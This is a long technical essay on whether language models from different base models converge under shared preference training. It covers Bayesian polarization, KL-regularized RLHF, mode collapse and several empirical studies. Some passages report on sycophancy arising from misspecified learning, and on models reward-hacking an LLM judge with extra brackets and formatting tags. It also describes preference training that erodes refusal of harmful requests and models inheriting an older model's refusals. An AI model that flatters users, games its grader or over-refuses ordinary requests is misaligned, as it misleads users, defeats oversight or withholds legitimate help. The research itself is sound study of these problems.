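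Suppose the second study had instead found that murders rose in both places. That result counts against deterrence whether or not murders had been expected to rise there, but it also strongly suggests that they had been. Because of the first study, the more optimistic person associates that expectation with deterrence, so their probability of deterrence still rises slightly, from 50.1% to 50.2%. The other person's falls to 47.7%.

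Pairs can polarize without the whole population splitting into camps. For the population to split, people who already favour the claim must also tend to answer the ancillary question in the way that makes the new signal support it. Benoît and Dubra show that this happens when people formed their opinions on earlier evidence that was ambiguous in the same way. Another round of familiar ambiguous ratings could therefore deepen an existing division among models, while an unfamiliar kind of feedback might move models on the same side of that division in different directions. In Benoît and Dubra's model, people start with a common prior before receiving private information, so their beliefs eventually converge, but the population can keep polarizing along the way.

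Some evidence can't polarize learners who agree on the likelihoods. Star ratings have the monotone likelihood ratio property if a higher rating always favours higher quality over lower quality more strongly than a lower rating does. Danenberg reports that Dixit and Weibull proved in 2007 that such signals can't push the less favourable learner's whole distribution down while pushing the more favourable learner's up. In 2013, Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff extended this to any signal about a single ordered unknown with finitely many values. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* adds that, under the monotone property, each learner expects more informative evidence to bring the other's average estimate closer to its own current average. But the trusting and suspicious learners have different likelihoods, so none of these results applies to them.

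With several unknowns, learners can polarize on all of them at once. In Danenberg's example, two people share likelihoods but disagree about whether the best economic policy and the best immigration policy are liberal or conservative. The more liberal person assigns probability 3/8 to both being liberal, 1/4 to each mixed combination and 1/8 to both being conservative. The other person swaps the 3/8 and the 1/8. They then learn that the two best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. The more liberal person's probability that the best economic policy is liberal rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and the same happens for immigration. The other person's probability falls from 3/8 to 1/4 on both issues. If all further evidence is equally probable in the two remaining cases, this polarization is permanent.

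Companies might similarly learn that users who want warmth also want encouragement, without learning whether most users want either. For two issues with two positions each, Danenberg proves that evidence of such a match is essentially the only kind that can permanently polarize learners on both. But no public signal can polarize them on every combination of positions. The more liberal person also doubles their probability that both policies should be conservative, from 1/8 to 1/4, so the two people move in the same direction on that combination.

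### Learners with no true hypothesis

A learner is misspecified if none of its hypotheses matches the process that produces the evidence. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states the main result, which Robert Berk proved in 1966. When a learner's own actions don't affect the evidence, its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For an actual approval rate ρ and a hypothesized rate q, the divergence is

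D(ρ, q) = ρ ln(ρ/q) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − q))

Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) shows that the odds on the worse of two hypotheses shrink roughly as e^(−n × difference in divergence) after n observations. Suppose users approve an answer 65% of the time. The trusting learner allows only rates of 70% and 30%, whose divergences are 0.006 and 0.260, so it settles on 70% and concludes that the answer is good. The suspicious learner, which allows only 60% and 40%, settles on 60% and concludes that the answer is bad. If the approval rate were exactly 50%, each learner's two hypotheses would fit equally well and its opinion would never settle.

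A learner can therefore grow more confident even when its hypotheses are inadequate. If every user approved, the trusting learner would become more and more certain that the answer was good, while still expecting 30% of users to disapprove.

Even a small difference in the hypotheses that two learners allow can reverse a conclusion. In an example adapted from Acemoglu and colleagues, both learners expect users to approve good answers at least 75% of the time. One allows any approval rate up to 25% for bad answers, while the other allows only rates up to 1%. If users approve an answer 24.5% of the time, the first learner correctly concludes that the answer is bad. The closest rates the second learner allows are 1% and 75%. By Kullback–Leibler divergence, 75% is slightly closer, so the second learner becomes certain that the answer is good.

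*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users who are wrong. The learner in the paper always assumes that if users approve flattering answers at rate θ, they approve honest ones at rate 1 − θ. Suppose users actually approve 80% of honest answers and 60% of flattering ones. A model that only flatters gets 60% approval, infers that honesty would get 40%, and keeps flattering. A model that is always honest gets 80% approval, infers that flattery would get 20%, and stays honest. If the learner could represent the two rates separately and knew both, it would choose honesty.

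The two models stay apart partly because each receives ratings only of its own answers. If they pooled equal numbers of ratings, the best-fitting θ would be 0.4 for both, and both would choose honesty. Xu and colleagues' proof also assumes a learner that updates its beliefs and then chooses the best action given those beliefs, which ordinary preference training doesn't literally do.

### Whether data about the raters would restore agreement

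A commenter on the post about Jaynes's example objected that estimates of Mr N's trustworthiness should converge too. By the same reasoning, enough ratings should reveal what the raters reward, and sometimes they do. Suppose each learner now considers both accounts of the users. The trusting learner starts out 90% sure that users reward quality, and the suspicious learner 90% sure that they reward flattery. Both still start out 50% sure that the answer is good, and users in fact approve it 70% of the time.

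With the original rates, only a good answer rated by quality-seeking users would get 70% approval, so enough data would identify that case. But if flattery-seeking users approved bad answers 70% of the time and good ones 30%, the reverse of quality-seeking users, a good answer rated by quality-seekers would produce the same data as a bad answer rated by flattery-seekers. The table shows each learner's probability that the answer is good.

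| Ratings | Trusting, original rates | Suspicious, original rates | Trusting, mirrored rates | Suspicious, mirrored rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 93% | 17% | 90% | 10% |
| 300 | over 99% | 99% | 90% | 10% |

With the original rates, the learners polarize during the first 20 ratings but agree by the 300th. With mirrored rates, they agree perfectly about how often users approve but never agree about the answer.

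Learning whether a source is informative is harder when people influence each other. In *Learning about Informativeness*, Huang (2026) considers people who choose in turn, each seeing a private signal and all earlier choices. An observer who saw the signals would eventually learn whether they were informative, but one who sees only the choices may not. If uninformative signals are rarely extreme, few people break with the majority, and their consensus looks much like one based on real information. Ratings could have the same problem if users see earlier ratings before giving their own. Huang's assumptions rule out an uninformative source that perfectly mimics an informative one. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) finds that even Bayesians with a common prior can end up with different beliefs if they can't separate noise in communication from information about the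 world.

Ratings of answers whose quality both learners already know would help. In the mirrored case, if 14 of 20 ratings of a known good answer were approvals, the suspicious learner's probability that users reward quality would rise from 10% to 99%. Developers can check answers in arithmetic or programming, but this is harder for career advice, where the learners may not agree on which answers are good. The results also carry over to other subjects only if users judge answers there the same way, and users might reward accuracy in arithmetic but flattery about their own poems.

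### What counts as a reading in a neural network

Developers begin interpreting the evidence before training, when they decide what to extract from a record. One company might use only the star rating while another also uses the written comment. Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, shows how such a difference can polarize learners. Two people start out 70% and 30% confident in a claim and receive the same two-part report. The first part takes no effort to examine and weakly supports the claim, while the second takes effort and counts more strongly against it. The person at 70% doesn't find the second part worth the effort and rises to 78%, while the person at 30% examines it and falls to 14%.

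The training objective also partly determines how a learner interprets the evidence. The Bradley–Terry formula is an explicit likelihood, but two companies can use it and get different results, because it doesn't determine which features of an answer the network uses to produce its score. Xu and colleagues describe a learner's set of hypotheses as standing for a network's inductive biases (the patterns it tends to learn first) and the limits on what it can represent.

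Two linear reward models can learn opposite preferences from the same data. Suppose that in every training pair one answer is warm and accurate and the other is cold and inaccurate, and that users choose the warm, accurate one 88% of the time. A model fits these data if it scores that answer 2 points higher, whether the difference comes from warmth or accuracy. Suppose also that one network represents warmth three times as strongly as accuracy, and the other does the reverse. Both start with zero weights, so they initially predict an even split for every pair. Gradient training gives the first network 1.8 points for warmth and 0.2 for accuracy, and the second 0.2 for warmth and 1.8 for accuracy. If users then choose between a warm, inaccurate answer and a cold, accurate one, the first network predicts that 83% will prefer the warm answer, and the second predicts 17%. Training pairs that separated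 warmth from accuracy would remove the disagreement.

A network's reading of feedback can be defined as how a given set of records changes its behaviour, including on prompts outside those records. To measure it, researchers could train two networks to behave alike on a set of test prompts, then train both on the same new feedback and compare the changes. Matching the networks first would help separate differences in reading from differences in prior. Comparing finished models, such as the "Love" and "Freedom" reward models, can't separate the two. The control is imperfect because networks with matching outputs may still differ internally and so respond differently to the next round of feedback.

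## How training holds a model near its starting point

Two models that interpret every rating the same way can still remain different if training limits how far each can move. The third premise of the argument for convergence is that evidence eventually outweighs the starting point, as it did for the learners with Beta priors. The usual RLHF objective works against this by penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point.

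### The objective and its solution

For a prompt x, developers train the model π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers y that π gives. The reference model π_ref is usually the assistant after supervised fine-tuning, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far π has moved from it:

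KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y given x) × ln[π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)]

The sum runs over all answers. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that the reference rarely gives. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly training penalises divergence from the reference.

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, gives a short proof of the solution. At the maximum, a small change in any answer's probability must leave the objective unchanged, provided that the probabilities still add up to one. This requires r(x, y) − β ln[π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)] to have the same value for every answer, so

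new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. The objective is strictly concave, so it has no other maximum.

Bayes' rule has the same form. It multiplies a prior by a likelihood and then rescales the product. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. Fan calls exp(reward/β) a pseudo-likelihood because it isn't the probability of any observation.

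That difference affects convergence. Each user reaction doubled the odds for the Bayesian learners in the earlier example, but a reward model condenses all the ratings into one score. If 73% of users prefer the encouraging answer to the cautious one, the Bradley–Terry model gives the encouraging answer a reward advantage of 1, whether the developer collected a thousand comparisons or a million. More ratings make the estimate more accurate but not larger, and the solution applies it only once.

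### Two models with the same reward

Taking logarithms turns the solution into a sum, as in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026): the new log-probability equals the old one plus reward/β plus a constant. The constant cancels when we compare two answers, y₁ and y₂:

new log-odds = reference log-odds + (r₁ − r₂)/β

If models A and B have the same rewards and β, the last term is the same for both. Subtracting B's equation from A's removes it, so the difference between their log-odds is exactly what it was before training. This holds for every pair of answers and any reward function.

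Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and model A gives the encouraging one 20% of the time while model B gives it 1% of the time. With a reward advantage of 1 and β = 1, training multiplies each model's odds of giving that answer by e, or about 2.72. A rises to about 40% and B to about 3%. A's odds are still about 25 times B's, but the total variation distance between the models has doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. More users expressing the same preference would not move either model further.

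The penalty explains why B stops so early. Raising B to 40% as well would increase its average reward by 0.39 but incur a divergence penalty of 1.19, whereas A gains 0.20 for a penalty of 0.11. Christian and colleagues point out that the difference between two models' log-probabilities can be treated as the reward that would turn the first model into the second. To match A, B would need an extra reward advantage of 3.2, equivalent to a preference shared by 96% of users. A fixed reference thus acts much like a stubborn agent in models of opinion dynamics, who always gives some weight to an initial opinion.

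Both models also end up giving the encouraging answer well under 73% of the time, although 73% of users prefer it. A better reward model would not fix this, because Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the reference model's bias carries over even when the reward model represents preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with another from a broad family of divergences doesn't remove the bias either.

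DPO depends on the reference model in the same way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives DPO's implicit reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its reference probability. The stored comparisons therefore determine how far an answer's probability should move relative to the reference, not the level it should reach.

### Replacing the reference after each round

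Developers can replace the reference during training with a recent copy of the model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends this because the penalty can come to dominate the objective and shrink the updates. If every round reaches the ideal solution, each one multiplies the odds by e again in the example:

| Rounds | Model A | Model B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.0% | 19.0 |
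| 1 | 40.5% | 2.7% | 37.8 |
| 3 | 83.4% | 16.9% | 66.5 |
| 5 | 97.4% | 60.0% | 37.4 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 3.1 |

The difference in log-odds never changes, but the gap in probability widens until the third round and then closes, because neither probability can exceed 100%.

Each round applies the same reward again, as if the developer had collected new evidence, so this convergence isn't Bayesian merging. After eight rounds, both models almost always give the encouraging answer, although 27% of users prefer the other one.

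In theory, replacing the reference is the same as weakening the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive that the optimum after i rounds is the same as that of a single run with a penalty of β/i. But when they trained a small model, Pythia 1B, to summarize Reddit posts, no single β they tried worked as well as replacing the reference. A separate reward model rated the trained model's summary above a reference summary 78% of the time with replacement, compared with 62% under a fixed reference. They attribute the advantage to training that settles in regions where the reward model is more accurate, which suggests that the path of training can matter as much as the optimum. On the larger of their two Qwen models, the methods did about equally well.

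### Answers that earn the same reward

Repeated rounds close the gap only if one answer receives a higher reward than the other. When two answers receive the same reward, the solution leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, however many times the developer replaces the reference model.

Suppose a programming problem has two correct answers, P and Q, that earn equal reward. Model A gives P 40% of the time, Q 10% and a wrong answer 50%. Model B gives P 10% of the time, Q 40% and a wrong answer 50%. The distance between them is 0.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the ideal solution concentrates on the best-rewarded answers among those the reference could give. Both models then always answer correctly, but A gives P 80% of the time and Q 20%, while B does the reverse, so the distance between them doubles to 0.6.

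Real training often changes the ratio too, in favour of whichever solution was already more common. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses, but every correct answer earns the same reward. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms in five domains, the chance that two correct answers to the same problem used different solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

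Their explanation is a feedback loop in which the model samples the leading solution more often, so training reinforces it more often. In their simplified mathematical model, which has no KL penalty, the score behind each correct answer rises in proportion to

(probability of that answer) × (probability of a wrong answer)

For A, the score of P therefore starts rising four times as fast as the score of Q. If we treat all wrong answers as a single answer, then once A is correct 95% of the time, it gives P about 89% of the time and Q about 6%. B ends up with the reverse. The difference between the models has grown even though both received the same rewards, which favor neither P nor Q. The distance between them is now 0.82, compared with 0.6 under the ideal solution.

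Released models show a pattern consistent with this. d'Aliberti and colleagues collected eight answers per problem from each of seven commercial and open-weight models. For all 21 pairs of models, pooling four answers from each model gave more distinct solutions than taking eight from only one of the two, on average. The models therefore tend to favour different solutions, though the comparison can't establish that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

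*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so rare successes count more. Two equally rewarded answers then have the same target probability regardless of the starting point, which would bring models A and B together. Restoring the KL penalty would pull each model partway back towards its own reference model.

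### Where trained networks depart from the formula

The formula applies to each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Fan notes that common algorithms optimize only approximations to the objective. Korbak and colleagues mention experiments in which average reward during RLHF rises roughly in line with the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The Bayesian account doesn't yet explain this pattern.

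With a limited number of training steps, a model that rarely gives the better answer also learns more slowly. In the example with two answers, a batch of 16 sampled answers contains at least one encouraging answer 97% of the time for A but only 15% of the time for B. Under the simplified gradient rule, A's log-odds at first rise about 16 times as fast as B's. If training stops early, the difference between their log-odds has grown, although under the formula it should stay constant.

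Reinforcement learning also tends to keep a model near its starting point even without an explicit penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that training on a model's own samples favours the solutions to a new task with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. This is compatible with the loss of diversity, because a model that comes to give only the answer it already gave most often hasn't moved very far. If A in the programming example gave only P, its divergence from the start would be 0.92, compared with 2.30 if it gave only Q.

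A network's limited capacity can add to the collapse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that cannot represent the ideal solution, which would remove all wrong answers and keep the original ratios among the correct ones. The paper predicts qualitatively that as β falls, training will instead move the network towards distributions it can represent, which may put nearly all the probability on a few correct answers. If so, a developer who lowers β to make two models converge may find that each collapses onto a different answer.

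Training on one prompt also changes a model's responses to other prompts, and does so differently in different networks, so the log-odds difference between A and B can change even on questions that nobody rated. This can happen through the network's final layer, which turns features into token probabilities for every prompt. Tomihari found that this layer changed fastest relative to its total change during training. These effects could narrow or widen the gap between the models, and the formula can't predict which.

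### Choosing β and the reference

A large β keeps each model close to its own start, so differences persist. With a small β, two models converge if they share a reward, training reaches the optimum, and there is a single best answer to which both reference models give some probability. In the example with two answers, β = 0.1 brings A and B within one percentage point of each other. But such a small penalty also makes a model almost certain to give an answer that users only modestly prefer. Xiao and colleagues point out that if 51% of users prefer an answer, the best strategy with no penalty is to give it every time.

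A weak penalty also exposes the models to errors in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without any penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty. The unpenalized models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags. The teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

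Only the ratio of reward to β affects the solution, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two companies that agree on which answers are better and use the same β can therefore still train with different effective penalties, if their rewards have different scales. A difference in effective penalty can also narrow the gap between two models. If B trained with β = 0.24 while A kept β = 1, both would reach 40% in the example. With the same settings, B would overshoot A on answers with a larger reward advantage. Companies that train separate reward models may also rank answers differently, since reward models can differ with the base model.

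The choice of reference model can matter more than β. If two companies penalized departures from the same third model, with the same reward and β, the formula would give both the same target. Their own starting points would then affect only how training reached that target.

A developer can also remove the reference model from the target. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Each answer's optimal probability is then proportional to exp(reward), so both A and B should give the encouraging answer 73% of the time, matching the users. In tests, a version restricted to responses that resemble natural language reduced the divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so both models moved closer to the target but did not reach it.

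The target in supervised fine-tuning doesn't include a reference model either. Fan notes that with enough examples and capacity, it fits the distribution of the example answers, which is the same for any two models trained on them. It also moves models further from where they began. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that it causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. So if two companies fine-tune their models on a common set of their users' preferred answers, they may erase more of the models' initial differences than if they used the same ratings as a reward, at least on the kinds of prompts the examples cover.

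## Experiments that give different base models the same training data

The formula for the KL-penalized solution describes two models that share a reward and reach the exact optimum. Researchers have also given the same training data to models with different starting points in experiments. Five studies are the most relevant to convergence, though none used feedback from the models' own customers.

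Christian and colleagues, who described the "Love" and "Freedom" reward models, trained new reward models on identical preferences to see how long such differences last. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tracked how two families of assistants balance honesty and kindness during preference training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed models' stances on political and moral topics. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compared branches of one model that differed only in the last text they trained on before post-training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for reward models and used it to compare the effects of the starting model and the preference data.

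| Study | Difference at the start | Shared training | Measurement | Repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Llama, Gemma or Qwen, 2–3 billion parameters | 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs | Scores for value-laden words | None reported |
| Murthy and colleagues | Llama or Qwen, 7–8 billion | One of two preference datasets | Choice of polite remarks | None reported |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Llama or Qwen, 3–8 billion | Fine-tuning, then preferences | Stances on 11 topics | None reported |
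| Lu and colleagues | Last 500 million pretraining tokens, 1 billion parameters | Fine-tuning, then preferences or arithmetic | Refusal of harmful requests | Three seeds |
| Malik and colleagues | Several open-weight models | One or both of two preference mixtures | Picking the right answer from four | Best run reported |

Christian et al. and Murthy et al. started with instruction-tuned releases, which their developers had already post-trained, so these weren't base models in the strict sense.

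### How much shared data closes a gap

Christian and colleagues measured a reward model's values by using it to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. They compared the ranks of two groups of words from a psychological dictionary. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships.

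Among ten leading public reward models, the Llama-based ones ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. On average, a Gemma-based model's ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already show the difference in the probabilities they give to these words, so it predates reward training.

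The public models came from several developers who used different data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from instruction-tuned versions of the same two small models and used identical settings for both, including low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. On the 77,000 pairs of the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints, and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Both models had moved towards each other until then, as the Gemma model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "decision".

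The researchers trained on sets of between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, most of them from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. Larger sets left smaller gaps, and the difference between Llama and Gemma faded only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the pairs mattered little. These results are hard to reconcile with the plateau in the Skywork run, which began when the models had yet to see about 26,000 of the pairs. If those pairs didn't narrow the gap, it isn't clear why another 29,000 from a different dataset should have. The plateau comes from a single prompt and a single pair of runs, so chance may explain part of the discrepancy.

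A large company can easily collect 100,000 comparisons, and Meta's heart-prediction model used a million examples. But more data did not always bring the models closer together. Christian and colleagues also trained a reward model from Qwen2.5-3B, which favoured communion words even more strongly than Gemma. Training on about 100,000 Skywork pairs didn't narrow its gap from the other two models, and if anything widened it. Two public reward models from another group, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That group had added a regularizer, a term in the training objective that preserves the starting model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues suggest that it may also have preserved the starting model's values. Training the same two models on the same pairs without the regularizer would test this.

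Limited coverage in the training data seems a likelier cause of the gaps in Christian and colleagues' own runs than a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't have. The pairs compare whole answers to ordinary requests, and presumably few of them bear on whether freedom is greater than love. Training therefore does little to change those scores directly, and each model may keep much of its initial preference. The threshold of 100,000 pairs may also be too low for larger models. Across 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the difference over "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with model size.

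Murthy and colleagues found persistent differences in assistants too. They used a model of polite speech from cognitive science. In each test someone has, for example, baked a cake, and the speaker's real opinion of it is between one and five stars. The assistant chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The cognitive model gives each remark a probability proportional to

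exp(α × [ω_inf × information + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × impression])

Information measures how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, and kindness measures how good an opinion the listener will infer from it. Impression measures how well the remark makes the speaker appear to strike a particular balance φ between those two aims, where 1 is purely informative and 0 is purely kind. The constant α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. Murthy and colleagues inferred the three weights and φ from each assistant's choices.

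Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on either UltraFeedback, which contains AI-generated ratings, or HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences from Anthropic. They used either direct preference optimization (DPO) or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, for a total of eight combinations. With both datasets and both algorithms, Qwen put more weight on information and less on impression than Llama did. Both models put more weight on information when trained on UltraFeedback than on HH-RLHF, but training on the same dataset did not bring their profiles together.

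Christian and colleagues cite this work as showing gaps between models that are largest at the start and then narrow without closing. Murthy and colleagues do report that the profiles failed to converge. They also report that the largest shifts came in the first quarter of training, but this doesn't show that the gap narrowed, because two models can both shift a long way while the gap between them stays the same. They found one case of near agreement, under PPO, where φ settled at about 0.7 in all four combinations of model and dataset. Under DPO, it came close to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, which may be why the two models agreed on φ. Even then, their weights on information and impression differed.

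### What the shared data can teach

If coverage limits convergence, data that directly address a disputed question should move models further. Bhatia and colleagues tested this with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. They sampled five answers to each question, and GPT-4o classified every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time.

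Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the base models' answers. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the neutral share of Llama 3B's answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and approached its peak within the first 9% of training steps. On Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, the neutral share barely changed and the supportive share rose by 15 points. Qwen 4B's answers shifted in the same directions. These shifts match the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

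These results fit the expectation that imitating the same examples makes models more similar than learning from the same ratings does. But the models may converge on behavior that nobody chose. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals by GPT-3.5, the model used in the original conversations. Two companies' models could both pick up the older model's reluctance to answer if fine-tuned on WildChat.

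Preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF changed the models' stances much less. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, though some are sizeable. On climate change, the supportive share rose by 20 points under PPO and by 27 under SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model.

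Bhatia and colleagues then trained on pairs of answers that differed more in stance. Another model wrote one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and they trained on these pairs twice, first marking the supportive answers as preferred and then the opposed ones. DPO now had large effects. On immigration, it raised Llama 3B's supportive share by 53 points with the first labelling and its opposed share by 46 points with the second. PPO still had little effect. In Llama 3B and Qwen 4B models fine-tuned on WildChat, it raised the preferred stance's share by at most 14 points on any topic. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and found that weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. However, the learning rate in their DPO runs was 20 times that in their PPO and SimPO runs, which may explain some of the difference between the algorithms.

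Their tables also show how differently the two model families responded to the same preference pairs. The figures below are averages over the 11 topics for the models fine-tuned on WildChat and then trained with DPO.

| Preferred answers | Change measured | Llama 3B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Rise in supportive share | 42 points | 44 points |
| Opposed | Rise in opposed share | 49 points | 23 points |

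The supportive pairs moved the two models about equally, but the opposed pairs moved Llama further on every topic. On climate change, the opposed pairs raised Llama's share of opposed answers by 57 points and Qwen's by only 8. Qwen's share of supportive answers fell by 37 points, but most of that shift went to neutral answers.

These figures measure how far each model moved, not how far apart the two ended up. The opposed pairs drove the models apart if they held similar stances after their shared fine-tuning, but may have brought them closer if Qwen was already more opposed. DPO's target depends on each model's own reference, so Qwen may also have moved less because it started with a lower probability of giving opposed answers. For the models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the paper prints identical changes for Llama and Qwen, presumably by mistake, so those results can't resolve these questions.

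### Models that match before the shared training

Lu and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity by making their models behave alike before the shared preference training began. They started with a partly trained version of the open model OLMo-2-1B, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens, and made six copies. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies were then fine-tuned on the same 100,000 examples, followed by DPO on the same 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

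After fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. The two also scored within about a point of each other on following instructions and on general ability. DPO on identical feedback, aimed at helpfulness, then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. The web branch had refused slightly more often than the safety branch before DPO, but afterward it refused about 7 points less often.

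The same contrast appeared with other kinds of shared training, and in a second model, Pythia-1B:

| Shared training after fine-tuning | Refusal lost, web branch | Refusal lost, safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 |
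| DPO on UltraFeedback, Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

The Chatbot Arena data come closest to deployment feedback, because they are votes by users of a public site that compares models. There were only about 20,000 usable comparisons, which may be why both branches lost less of their refusal behavior. The branches learned the greatest common divisor task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, so the safety branch didn't keep its refusals by failing to learn. A check of one DPO run also showed that the two branches' weights had changed by almost the same amount.

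Lu and colleagues measured refusal with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. A branch that is 99% likely to begin with a refusal and one that is 60% likely to do so therefore both count as refusing, so this measure can't establish that the branches had the same prior and responded differently to the feedback. The web branch may already have been closer to complying, in which case the same training would have made it comply sooner. Comparing the probabilities of refusal before DPO would help separate this explanation from a difference in how the branches responded.

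Both the content and the order of the pretraining text mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. On XSTest, one of their three sets of harmful requests, refusal fell by 34.8 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 50.7 points in the branch trained on it first.

The effect faded as the final window became a smaller share of pretraining. The difference between the web and safety branches fell from 9.1 points when the window equalled about 1% of earlier training to 3.0 points at 0.1%. It was about 0.5 points when the branches split from a model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens. A small change at the end of a full-length pretraining run may matter little. But rival companies' models differ throughout pretraining, and this experiment doesn't measure how much of that larger difference would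 survive.

The result did not extend to every behaviour. When Lu and colleagues tested the branches for sycophancy, the ranking depended on the scoring method. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests after DPO on OLMo, so better judgment about harm doesn't fully explain its retained caution.

### Reward models built from different starting models

In RLHF, the starting model can affect the result through both the assistant and the reward model that scores it. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several open-weight models on two preference mixtures, one from Skywork and one from the Tülu project. Skywork pairs helped the reward models judge safety and spot off-topic answers, while Tülu pairs helped them judge factual accuracy. In mathematics, the starting model mattered far more than the data, and reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B outperformed Llama-based ones with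 70 billion parameters.

Differences between reward models could keep two companies' assistants different even if the companies pooled all their users' comparisons. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, reward models kept some of the leanings of the language models they started from, towards agency words for Llama and communion words for Gemma. If each company trained a reward model from its own base model, that reward model might give a small bonus to answers the company's assistant already tended to give. Equal rewards leave the difference between two models' log-odds unchanged at the ideal solution, so these bonuses would increase it.

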